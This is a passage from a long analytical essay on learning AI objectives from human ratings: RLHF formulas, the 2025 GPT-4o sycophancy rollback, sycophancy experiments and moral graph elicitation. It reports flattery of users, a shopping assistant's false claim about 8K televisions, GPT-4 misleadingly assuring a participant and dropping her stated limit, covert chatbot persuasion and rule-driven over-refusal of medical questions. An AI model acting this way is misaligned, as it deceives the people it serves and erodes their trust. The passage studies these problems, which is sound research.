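A more hopeful view is that recommendations can teach people about themselves. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) says that being authentic involves understanding and acting on the desires one endorses, in Frankfurt's sense. Brown thinks that feeds frustrate people's second-order desires because clicks carry so little information about them. But an unexpected suggestion can lead someone to question who she is. His example of an inauthentic life is that of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents but really wants to paint. If her feed filled with painting lessons, she might wonder why she was seeing them.

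She might also draw the wrong conclusion. A feed often shows a post because similar users engaged with similar posts, so she may learn more about other lawyers than about herself. Brown therefore wants recommenders that explain their suggestions and let users adjust them. In the model of Della Lena and colleagues, she would also need some variety, since she would learn little from a feed that kept to its most popular combinations.

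### What designers can add, and what it costs

Companies already score posts on more than engagement. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, which adds 1 times a post's chance of a like, 3 times its chance of a comment, 10 times its chance of a share and 4 times its expected viewing time. It subtracts 6 times the chance that the post comes from a fake account, 7 times the chance that it is low-quality news and 10 times the chance that it is clickbait. An extra 30 percentage points on a post's chance of a share therefore offsets a 30% chance that it is clickbait. Users' clicks don't determine these relative weights, so somebody at the company has to choose them.

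Surveys can help with that choice. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user wants 1/(1 − q) items but watches p/(1 − p) more. If she says she would like to watch 10 and the company records her watching 19, then p/(1 − p) is 9 and p is 0.9. The company could then rely less on engagement when ranking that kind of content. It shouldn't simply minimise the time people regret, because that time would also be zero if nobody visited, and in the example of the funnier videos the user is happiest with one unwanted item per session.

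Some researchers try to build recommenders that separate impulse from value. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method of their own, which counts passive engagement only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. They also describe a "System 2" recommender by Agarwal and others, which uses data on when people come back. Returning is often a calmer decision than watching one more video, and in Kleinberg's model people stop coming when visits are no longer worth it.

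Long-run retention has its own problems. Unlike Kleinberg's user, a naive person keeps returning to a platform that does her no good. People can also return out of habit or, like the students on TikTok, for fear of being the only one to leave. And a system that plans far enough ahead to maximise retention has an incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy, as Carroll and colleagues describe. A company that switches from watch time to retention may therefore strengthen this incentive while reducing the problem with watch time.

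### Few answers and strategic clicks

A common objection to survey signals is that they are sparse and easy to game. Platforms do collect orders of magnitude more data on behaviour than on satisfaction, and Barua and colleagues consider surveys within feeds too infrequent and too general to model individual users. But a company could survey a random sample of users to find out whether gossip videos are more compulsive than science videos, then apply the result to its much larger records of behaviour. The sample is less useful for telling apart two people who watch the same gossip, one happily and one with regret, because the company has to ask them or let them write their preferences.

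Clicks are at least as open to gaming as survey answers. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people who use platforms with recommendations, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. An organised group would find it harder to flood a survey, because the company chooses whom to ask, whereas anyone can click. But if survey answers began to decide which posts spread, people would have a reason to reject everything from the other party, whatever they thought of it.

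Users can also correct a feed by clicking strategically. Fedorova and colleagues model a platform that learns too little about a minority's tastes and so shows them what the majority likes. If enough of the majority deliberately engage with something the minority would enjoy, the system starts recommending it to the minority. The researchers simulated this with records from the book site Goodreads, having most fans of the popular titles add niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of the niche books improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In their model, a company that maximises engagement gains too, because the participants click more than they otherwise would.

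## Learning an AI assistant's objective from human ratings

A company that builds a chat assistant can ask people which answers they prefer, instead of guessing from what they click. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks the assistant whether she was in the wrong. The assistant could flatter her by saying she did nothing wrong, or tell her frankly that she owes her sister an apology. The company can show people both answers, record which one they pick, and use their choices to train the assistant. Researchers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

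### From comparisons to an objective

The company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text, and usually trains it first on examples of good answers. It then collects comparisons, each made up of a request x, the answer a rater chose and the answer she rejected. It uses these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer y to a request x a score r(x, y). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), engineers often make the reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number.

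The scores have to predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

This is the logit formula for the commuter's choice between car and bus, with reward in place of utility and β set to 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it "a binary logit model". For choices among more than two answers, *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) starts from the economist Daniel McFadden's version of the model and replaces utility with reward.

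Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73% of raters pick a flattering answer and 27% a frank one, the best fit scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Only the difference affects the fit, so scores of 1 and 0 fit as well as 101 and 100. The reward model can therefore rank the flattering answer above the frank one without any information about whether either is good.

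In the last step, the score becomes the assistant's objective. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes, the company trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started with:

objective = average of r(x, y) − λ × (distance from the earlier model).

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The assistant maximizes this objective by multiplying the earlier probability of each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose it used to flatter half the time. If λ is 1, it will now flatter 73% of the time, as often as the raters chose flattery. If λ is 0.25, the odds become exp(4) to 1, and it will flatter 98% of the time. Some companies use a shortcut called direct preference optimization,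 which relies on the same comparisons and formula but needs no separate reward model.

The difference of +1 also doesn't show who disagreed. It could mean that every rater picks flattery 73% of the time, or that 73 raters in 100 always want it and 27 never do. In the second case, an assistant that flatters 98% of the time almost always gives the 27 an answer they would reject. The *Survey* warns that pooling many people's comparisons doesn't recover a neutral "human preference".

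### Asking now or asking later

Suppose the raters had each brought a quarrel of their own, and the company asked them again a day later. If only 27% still picked the flattering answer, the fitted difference would be about −1, and with λ at 0.25 the assistant would be frank 98% of the time. Waiting a day to ask would have reversed the assistant's behaviour. Companies mostly ask right away. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that this rewards whatever earns immediate approval and can mislead when an answer's consequences come later.

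Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how the timing of judgements affects an assistant that advises shoppers. The assistant could see each product's price and features, but shoppers had to ask about them. One version learned from judgements made at the end of the conversation, and another from judgements made after the shopper found out whether the product met her needs. A language model played the shoppers and the raters during training, and 200 people then tried the finished assistants.

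| Average result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 if the shopper buys an unsuitable product, 0 if she buys nothing, and the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid if she buys a suitable one. The regret rate is based on whether buyers kept or returned what they bought. The two assistants would have seemed equally good if compared by immediate ratings. In one of the researchers' examples, an assistant trained on immediate judgements told a shopper that two televisions had the 8K resolution she wanted, when none on offer did.

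The outcomes used in training were simulated, and the simulations could be wrong. But as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant said about the products, the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

The shoppers wanted the same thing before and after the delay, which only corrected their beliefs about what they had bought. In Bernheim's terms, it improved their indirect judgements. If a woman has quarrelled with her sister, a day's delay may also change what she cares about, because her anger may fade. The experiment therefore doesn't show that her later rating would be better.

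### Separating values from errors

Her choices can't show it either. As with the commuter, the same choices also fit a rater who values the frank answer more but usually picks what she values less. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns this problem. More data can't solve it, because both accounts predict the same choice in every comparison she could face.

Nobody believes that raters systematically pick what they value less, but more plausible disputes have the same form. Let v be how much more the woman values the flattering answer, and let b be how much her anger adds to its appeal. Her immediate choices show only that v + b = 1. If we assume that her choices a day later are free of error, v is −1 and b is 2. If we assume instead that her immediate choices are free of error, v is 1, b is 0, and something has distorted her judgement by −2 overnight.

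One way forward is to assume a particular kind of error. In 2016 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this with models that infer the preferences of people who may be present-biased. The woman with the phone, for example, rejects scrolling on Monday if it would do her more than 6 units of harm, but on Tuesday only if it would do more than 12. An observer who assumes present bias can infer that scrolling is worth 6 to her and that β is 6/12, or 0.5. He would conclude that when scrolling does her 10 units of harm, it leaves her worse off by 4 overall.

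Another observer might assume that she weighs the future properly but, on Monday, can imagine only half the pleasure she will feel on Tuesday. Scrolling is then worth 12 to her, which is 2 more than the 10 she loses by it. Both observers can explain every choice she makes, so deciding between them would require other evidence, such as how much she says she is enjoying herself while she scrolls. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a list of known biases may leave out an important one, and that a system can't reliably learn people's biases along with their preferences unless somebody first limits the kinds of error it considers possible.

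*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that fitting an ordinary reward model also requires an assumption about how people choose. It uses a game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose a rater compares two clips of three moves each. In one, the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up a coin, scoring −2. In the other, it drives towards the goal and picks up nothing, scoring −3. A rater who thinks ahead prefers the second clip. If the engineers assume that she only adds up the points within each clip, they may infer from her choice that coins are bad.

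In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) concludes that training AI on people's choices is not enough to make it ethical, because people can be mistaken. Somebody still has to decide whose choices to use and which to leave out.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its assistant ChatGPT. The updated model, released on the 24th and 25th, flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on the 28th.

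OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. An update to GPT‑4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably made the shift towards flattery worse. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

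Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so the company went ahead. OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which answers they preferred in side-by-side comparisons. These are much the same kinds of evidence as the new reward signal, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the signal had gone wrong. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release, but said afterwards that it would.

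### What people prefer and what serves them

The best evidence on flattery since then comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, and the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

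In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues then measured how such answers affect people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a franker one. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts, these effects did not change significantly with whether the answer sounded warm or mechanical, or whether people thought a human had written it.

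People nonetheless trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of the flattering models' responses about 9% higher. A company that trained on these ratings would make its assistant more flattering, and if it tracked how often people came back, it would probably think it had done well.

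The experiments measured intentions just after a conversation, so they don't show how many people failed to apologise, or whether they would have rated the answers differently the next day. The forum's votes are also only a rough standard, and they mainly reflect American norms. If the woman never apologises, part of the harm falls on her sister, and the woman may be content with that. Even a calm, fully informed rating of how the answer served her own welfare could therefore leave out the harm to her sister.

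People may not like every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring flattery, developed over four studies. People thought well of answers that scored high on excitement, but obsequious answers had no such advantage. Flattery was also linked to empathy, so training an assistant to seem more understanding might also make it more flattering.

### Preferences that people don't have yet

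Ratings can also be a poor guide to what a rater wants when she hasn't formed a preference. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) give the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. If an assistant asks what depth she wants, she can't answer, and if it recommends five pairs, she can't tell which tread would suit her.

They divide the features of a product into three kinds. A shopper can state her preference about the first kind, such as a price limit, if somebody asks. For the second kind, such as style, she may need to see some examples before she knows what she likes. For the third, such as fabric, she may need an explanation before she has any view. In a small study, 25 people answered questions about buying a sweater, and all of them needed examples or explanations for at least one feature. Participants could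 state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation.

The researchers then had five models help simulated shoppers, each based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. A model succeeded if the shopper chose the item the real person had bought or rated highly. When shoppers could answer any question, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time. When they needed examples or explanations to form some of their preferences, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. No model did better than 56% in any of the three product areas under these conditions, and none explained technical features without being asked. The models asked many questions, but they often described products in terms of features the shopper already knew.

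Newer models may do better, and simulated shoppers are simpler than real ones. The test also assumes that each shopper has a right item to discover. If people construct their preferences, as Slovic and others argue, the order in which an assistant explains fabrics might change which sweater a person wants. Rewarding the assistant for the final choice would then encourage it to teach people to want whatever it can most easily find, much as Carroll and colleagues' recommender did.

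### What developers write down

Developers don't rely on ratings alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their assistants should behave. OpenAI says that its document, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But the company considers several things when it chooses reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec. The GPT-4o update shows that a rule may have little effect if developers don't test whether a model follows it.

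Anthropic wrote a constitution for its assistant, Claude, and calls it a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though it accepts that Claude may not always live up to it. The company explains its reasons there as well as its intentions, which it thinks makes training more likely to instil good values. Reasons could help an assistant with cases that nobody foresaw, as Ben's reason helped his host with the second bowl of chips. Edelman and colleagues object that written principles lack structure, and a company's reasons may also differ from its users'.

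Neither kind of document removes the need to measure what is good for users. After the update, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should account for the shopper who later finds that her television isn't 8K, but it may miss the woman who still believes a year later that her sister was to blame. A rule against encouraging dependence would be similarly hard to apply, because a record of visits may not distinguish someone who asks for spreadsheet help every day from someone who asks for reassurance every day.

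### Alignment research without a definition of value

Researchers often don't define what they are trying to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% base values on principles. The annotators classed 66% of the papers as giving a thin account of values and 3% as giving a thick one.

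These figures come from a sample of papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works. All four works deal with assistants or with learning from human feedback, so the sample was bound to contain many papers about preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's account was thin or thick. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, so the finding about definitions is more reliable.

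A paper can be useful without defining value, just as an economist can predict what a shopper will buy without knowing why. Some of the papers deliberately leave value undefined, on the view that researchers can prevent disasters without settling the question first. But the lack of a definition matters more when a company uses the resulting method to decide what an AI assistant tells millions of people about their own quarrels. If "value" means whatever raters pick, one could call the flattering GPT-4o a failure of that method only by showing that raters would have picked something else.

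### The case for ratings

Developers keep using ratings partly because they take little effort to collect. A rater can pick the better of two answers without being able to write either one or explain her choice, and the reward model can then score any number of answers that nobody has rated.

Ratings also give some influence to people who disagree with the developer. A company that trained only on its own written idea of a good answer would decide every disputed question itself. OpenAI released its update because users' approval outweighed its testers' doubts. That was a mistake, but if the testers had disliked the model because it was too informal, the same procedure would have kept them from imposing their taste on users.

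This protection is weaker than it looks, because the developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions, decides when to ask them and sets the weight of each reward signal. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, only 29 gave the number of raters, which was usually below 100. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that they had trained a model on the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers. Some developers now use language models as raters, which is even cheaper but leaves much less reason to regard ratings as a check on the developer.

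How far to trust ratings depends on what the rater can see. Someone comparing two summaries of a page can check nearly everything that matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward models for narrow tasks like this, where people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. But someone comparing two pieces of advice about her sister can't yet see how either would turn out. A company could ask a sample of such users again a month later and compare their answers with their first ratings. It would still have to decide which to trust, but it would learn which kinds of advice people change their minds about and could give first ratings of those kinds less weight.

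## Giving AI systems a structured account of values

A second rating a month later can show that people regret a kind of advice, but not why. A woman who regrets the flattering answer about her quarrel may wish the assistant had been honest, or only that it had said less. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to work from an explicit record of such reasons, in a format people can inspect. They call such a format a *thick model of value*. It should limit what can count as a value without settling which values are right, much as a grammar excludes some strings of words but leaves speakers free to choose among the rest.

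They want institutions to use such records too. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment*, which announces the research programme, describes how a person's wish for connection is recorded as clicks in a recommender system, and then as daily active users and market share for the company that owns it. The company's final figure doesn't show what the person wanted.

### What written principles leave open

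Since a ranking omits reasons, an obvious fix is to write the reasons down, and developers already train assistants on written rules. Edelman and colleagues call this *values as text*, and they object to it when nothing specifies what a value is or how values relate to each other. Suppose an assistant is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers would help her pass, refusing might help her learn, and explaining the ideas would do a little of both, so all three fit the instruction. It is also hard to foresee how a new rule will interact with the old ones. If the developer later adds "but be safe", the assistant may start refusing every medical question.

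Free text can also include things that aren't values. People who are asked what matters to them may write "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values", which can summarize a considered position or merely show whose side they are on. When Anthropic invited the public to propose principles for an assistant in 2023, one result was "The AI should be fun." An assistant can also suggest a value during a long conversation and later treat the user's agreement as proof that she already held it.

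Edelman doesn't object to words as such. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview, he compares instructing a model to managing an employee, where the manager learns how much to spell out. He thinks a theory of values can show when one has said enough. Edelman and colleagues also exempt the law from their criticism because, although laws are text, courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting them.

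### Four ways to add structure

The simplest way to add structure is to restrict what counts as a value. If values are criteria that a person considers part of living well, then being close to her children may be a value, but getting rich is not if she wants the money for something else. London and Heidari's related proposal defines well-being by what people are able to do and be, so an assistant helps someone more by advancing her plans for her life than by saving her a few clicks.

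Another way is to count a rule as a norm only if a community follows it. On the podcast, Edelman describes a co-author's method by which a self-driving car could learn the rules of the road from watching traffic. The car estimates where other drivers want to go, then looks for moments when they put that goal aside, for instance by waiting at a red light. If many drivers do this in the same circumstances, they are probably following a norm. But the method could also pick up bad norms, because people put their own convenience aside for those too, as when people in a segregated town use the entrance assigned to their race.

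A test of fitness could exclude the town's rules. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that values are considerations that are beneficial from many points of view, as honesty tends to be. Social contract theorists ask whether people could justify a rule to everyone it affects. An AI moderator that bans anyone who uses a slur will ban members of a minority who have reclaimed one. A rule against using slurs as insults is easier to justify to everyone, including them.

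Finally, a system could accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, by correcting an error or by explaining when each of two conflicting values applies. For example, someone who is honest to the point of cruelty may come to see honesty as part of respecting the person she is talking to. Respect gives her a reason to be both honest and tactful, so she no longer has to choose between them every time they conflict.

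### From a slogan to a card

*Moral graph elicitation* combines a fixed format with judgements about improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried it with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Following Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria of choice that are not merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open and wants one that suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

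One structured account represents a value as a list of what a person attends to when she chooses. This distinguishes between people who would use the same word for what they value. For example, one person who values honesty may watch for claims that go beyond her evidence, while another watches for ways the listener could misunderstand her.

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and somebody asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good the rule protects, when they had lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. GPT-4 turned the answers into a *values card* with a title,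 a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask it to change the card.

One Christian participant began with "Do what Jesus would want you to do" and said abortion would be murder. GPT-4 asked about a hard decision she had faced. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was scared and mainly concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured, and she now looked to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card's list included actions that fit those beliefs and the consequences of not adhering to them.

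She accepted the card for Christians only, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. GPT-4 assured her that the card wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with all users and asked again. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked her and submitted the card without that limit. The assurance was misleading, since the exercise was meant to find values for answering anyone who asks.

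The card is less divisive than her opening words, as Klingefjord and colleagues intended, but this is partly because it omits what she was most sure of, that an abortion kills someone. That claim is about what people owe to another being, and it doesn't fit easily into a list of things she notices when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts of value are illusory because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value. She might well reply that her conflict with other participants was real and that the card left out what they disagreed about.

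### Building the graph

The software merged cards that would direct a person's attention to the same things, which left 85 values. GPT-4 then looked for pairs in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote short stories about people moving between them. In one story, the narrator used to push himself through routines because he believed discipline was the key to success. After a chat about astronomy, he reads about it for hours and concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and longer-lasting way to grow.

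Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from one value to the other and noted the context, such as "When motivation is an issue". The arrow from discipline to curiosity means that curiosity is a better way to get what discipline was for. There is no arrow between curiosity and a healthy family environment, because somebody who moves from one to the other is pursuing a different good. The finished graph had 100 arrows. In about 4% of cases, the researchers found no way to reconcile two values and did not recommend one over the other.

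To pick the winners, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method that Google developed to rank web pages by their links. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows gives a tie. PageRank also makes each value pass on part of its own score, usually 85%. If B scores 1, then

A = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

D = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57,

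and D wins.

This allows a value to win without being the most popular. On the abortion question, a card called "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more judgements came in, it rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. The evidence covers only one value on one question, though, and the card came from 22% of 60 conversations, or about 13 people.

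A company could use the graph to train an assistant. It would identify the context of a conversation, look up the winning value for that context, and have people or a language model rate how well each answer follows that value's card. A reward model could then learn from those ratings. The objective would still be a number, but raters would know what to look for. Klingefjord and colleagues also expect less harm from pushing any one value too far, because the relevant value changes with the context, for example when a user who wanted advice begins to panic.

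### What the trial showed

The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. About 89% felt that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about, and those who had started with slogans felt this as often as the rest. Three-quarters said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also ran two comparison studies of 300 people each on Pol.is, a website where participants vote on one another's statements. Moral graph elicitation scored higher on every question they compared.

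They also tested whether values apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw a mixture of cards and chose those that would be wise to apply to their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards from that question and 38.3% of the cards from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards generalise. But if a card about abortion suits a question about homework as well as a card about homework does, the cards may not give the specific guidance that was supposed to be their advantage over written principles.

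The best-known result is that 89% of participants agreed their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. They were asked this at the end, when each saw her value between one that others had judged wiser and one that they had judged less wise. Evidently, most people can see strangers rank another value above their own and still consider the result fair. This matters because the method covers divisive subjects such as abortion.

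Later descriptions of this result go beyond what participants were asked. The paper's abstract reports that 89% thought the final graph was fair, and an appendix reports that 89% of those with a less wise value endorsed the winning value over their own. Edelman and colleagues write that 89% found both the process and the output fair. But a participant who saw three of the 85 values could not judge the whole graph, and could accept that their own value lost fairly without thinking the winning value was better. Participants also didn't see how an assistant trained on the graph would behave. That training was left for later work by Klingefjord and colleagues, who also acknowledge that they didn't ask whether the right people had taken part. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models in general as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

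### Norms for a role

Participants said what they would attend to if they were answering the girl themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the best values for a person may not be the best for a language model, for example in therapy. A friend from church may reasonably pray with her, but a program that talks to millions of strangers is not in a friend's position.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues start from that position and argue that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role. Everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards. A system with a narrow task would follow the criteria for doing that task well, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think a person's preferences can't serve as the standard because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what matching them would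 mean. They expect many systems with different standards, instead of one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

They also object that developers who pool ratings confuse two kinds of judgement. A rater's preference takes everything into account, including what she would enjoy hearing, whereas a norm concerns one standard. In the quarrel example, a company could ask raters which answer a good adviser would give, and a rater who would enjoy flattery might still pick the frank answer. The standard could also protect people outside the conversation, since even a very satisfied client can see that an adviser shouldn't condemn her sister without hearing from her.

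People can agree on a norm without sharing a reason for it. The Christian participant and someone who supports abortion rights might both accept that an assistant shouldn't frighten the girl, one out of charity and the other out of concern for her autonomy. A fairly thin agreement may be an advantage here, because they don't have to decide which of them is wiser.

But people don't have the long experience of good general assistants that they have of good doctors, and they will disagree about whether an assistant should mention a user's drinking when he has only asked for a cocktail recipe. Agreement also depends on who takes part. Huck's neighbours had firm norms about runaway slaves, and Jim had no say in them. Requiring all stakeholders to agree would exclude such norms, but somebody still has to decide who the stakeholders are. Billions of people can't negotiate every standard, so developers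 may use software to estimate what those people would agree to. Edelman and colleagues favour research on this kind of simulated bargaining, but its results would depend on how accurately the software represents people who take no part in it.

### Steering the answers

An interviewer can influence what people say they value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

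| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice the pressure. The sample was small, with 26 people in the second row. All the shifts were towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

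In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 was supposed to find out people's values without changing them. Its stories about people moving from one value to another are more worrying than its interviews, because the researchers had it write them so that each move would look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They admit that a convincing story may sway people, and suggest using participants' own stories in future. The model could also write each story in reverse, for example with a narrator who drifts between enthusiasms until he learns discipline, to see how many people agree with both versions. The finished graph contained only one small cycle of values, each supposedly wiser than the last, but the scarcity of cycles is reassuring only if participants also read stories that pointed the other way.

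Users also have reasons to mislead a system that acts on the values they profess. Edelman imagines the owner of an event space near Berlin whose software agent gives a discount to a group that teaches sustainable farming. Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, objects that a rival group's agent could invent a history of farming workshops and create fake websites to support it. Edelman agrees that such markets would need reputations and ways to verify claims, and leaves that problem to the many people already working on it.

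### Whose theory of value?

Any format for values will suit some people's values better than other people's. Rutt asks how Edelman can avoid building his own values into the format. Edelman proposes testing that it can express values people already hold, and that it can't express things nobody would call a value, such as the words "purple flamingos". This is a sensible test, but its result depends on who chooses the examples. A good example to include would be the Christian participant's belief that only one faith is true, which her card failed to express.

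The format would do better with Huck in one respect. If an interviewer asked for his principles, he would say that helping Jim is stealing. But if the interviewer asked what he noticed when he lied to the slave hunters, he might talk about Jim's hopes and family, and the card would record better reasons than his own theory gives him. The interviewer also has to check, though, that a person considers such attention part of living well. Huck thinks he was being weak, so he might say no, and the interviewer would then discard the best thing about him, his attention to Jim.

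Smart and colleagues use a stricter idea of thickness from anthropology. They look for accounts of values that are hard to separate from the lives of the people who hold them. They argue that even recent work on accommodating many values is rooted in orthodox economics, and 87% of the papers they reviewed used some form of utility maximisation. Klingefjord and colleagues want a card to apply in situations its author never faced, so they have to separate it from her life to some extent. By Smart and colleagues' standard, a card that omits the pregnancy scare, the Bible reading and the limit to fellow Christians is rather thin.

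### Could simpler tools do the same work?

A defender of utility functions can reply, as in the case of Ben and the chips, by describing each outcome in enough detail to include the reasons. Twenty yes-or-no features already give more than a million possible outcomes (2²⁰), but nobody has to rank them one by one. A utility function that adds up a weight for each feature needs only 20 numbers, plus some more where features affect one another. The hard part is finding the right features, and interviewing people about what they attend to is a good way to look for them.

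Edelman and colleagues point out that a researcher who wants to learn whether somebody values integrity has to know to ask about keeping promises under pressure, so she already relies on a theory of what integrity is. A defender of the thin conception can accept this and still store the answers as a ranking. Klingefjord and colleagues come close to this when they suggest training a reward model on pairs of answers, ordered by the positions of the values behind them in the graph. A utility function could probably reproduce the resulting behaviour, but it would not include the cards and stories, which people would need to dispute an arrow or decide what to do in a case the graph doesn't cover.

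Defenders of written principles can reply that language models already interpret them well. Edelman and colleagues call this ability remarkable, and Klingefjord and colleagues grant that asking a model to be "wise" or "context appropriate" could work. But the latter object that nobody could then know which values the model was applying, or ensure that they were the best available rather than the average of its training data. Cards would help with this if the model used them to form its answer and didn't merely cite them. But cards, like principles, are text, and a model still has to interpret an entry like "feelings of loyalty and blessing". On the podcast, Edelman complains that Claude's constitution leaves words like "helpful" undefined. This criticism applies better to a short list of principles than to a document that explains its reasons, as Anthropic's now does.

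Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate the advantage of cards with a conversation about a boy who won't take his Ritalin. GPT-4, working from cards, responds to what matters at each point, while Claude 2.1, working from principles in its own constitution, keeps suggesting a talk with the doctor. But the models differ as well as the formats, and one of the researchers played the parent in the conversation with GPT-4. A fairer test would give one copy of a model the cards and another copy a set of principles with reasons, ask both about situations that neither text covers, and have the people who supplied the values judge the answers without knowing which copy gave them. If both copies did equally well, the main remaining argument for cards would be that people can see which value an answer relied on and challenge it.

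## What regulators must decide when they count or police utility

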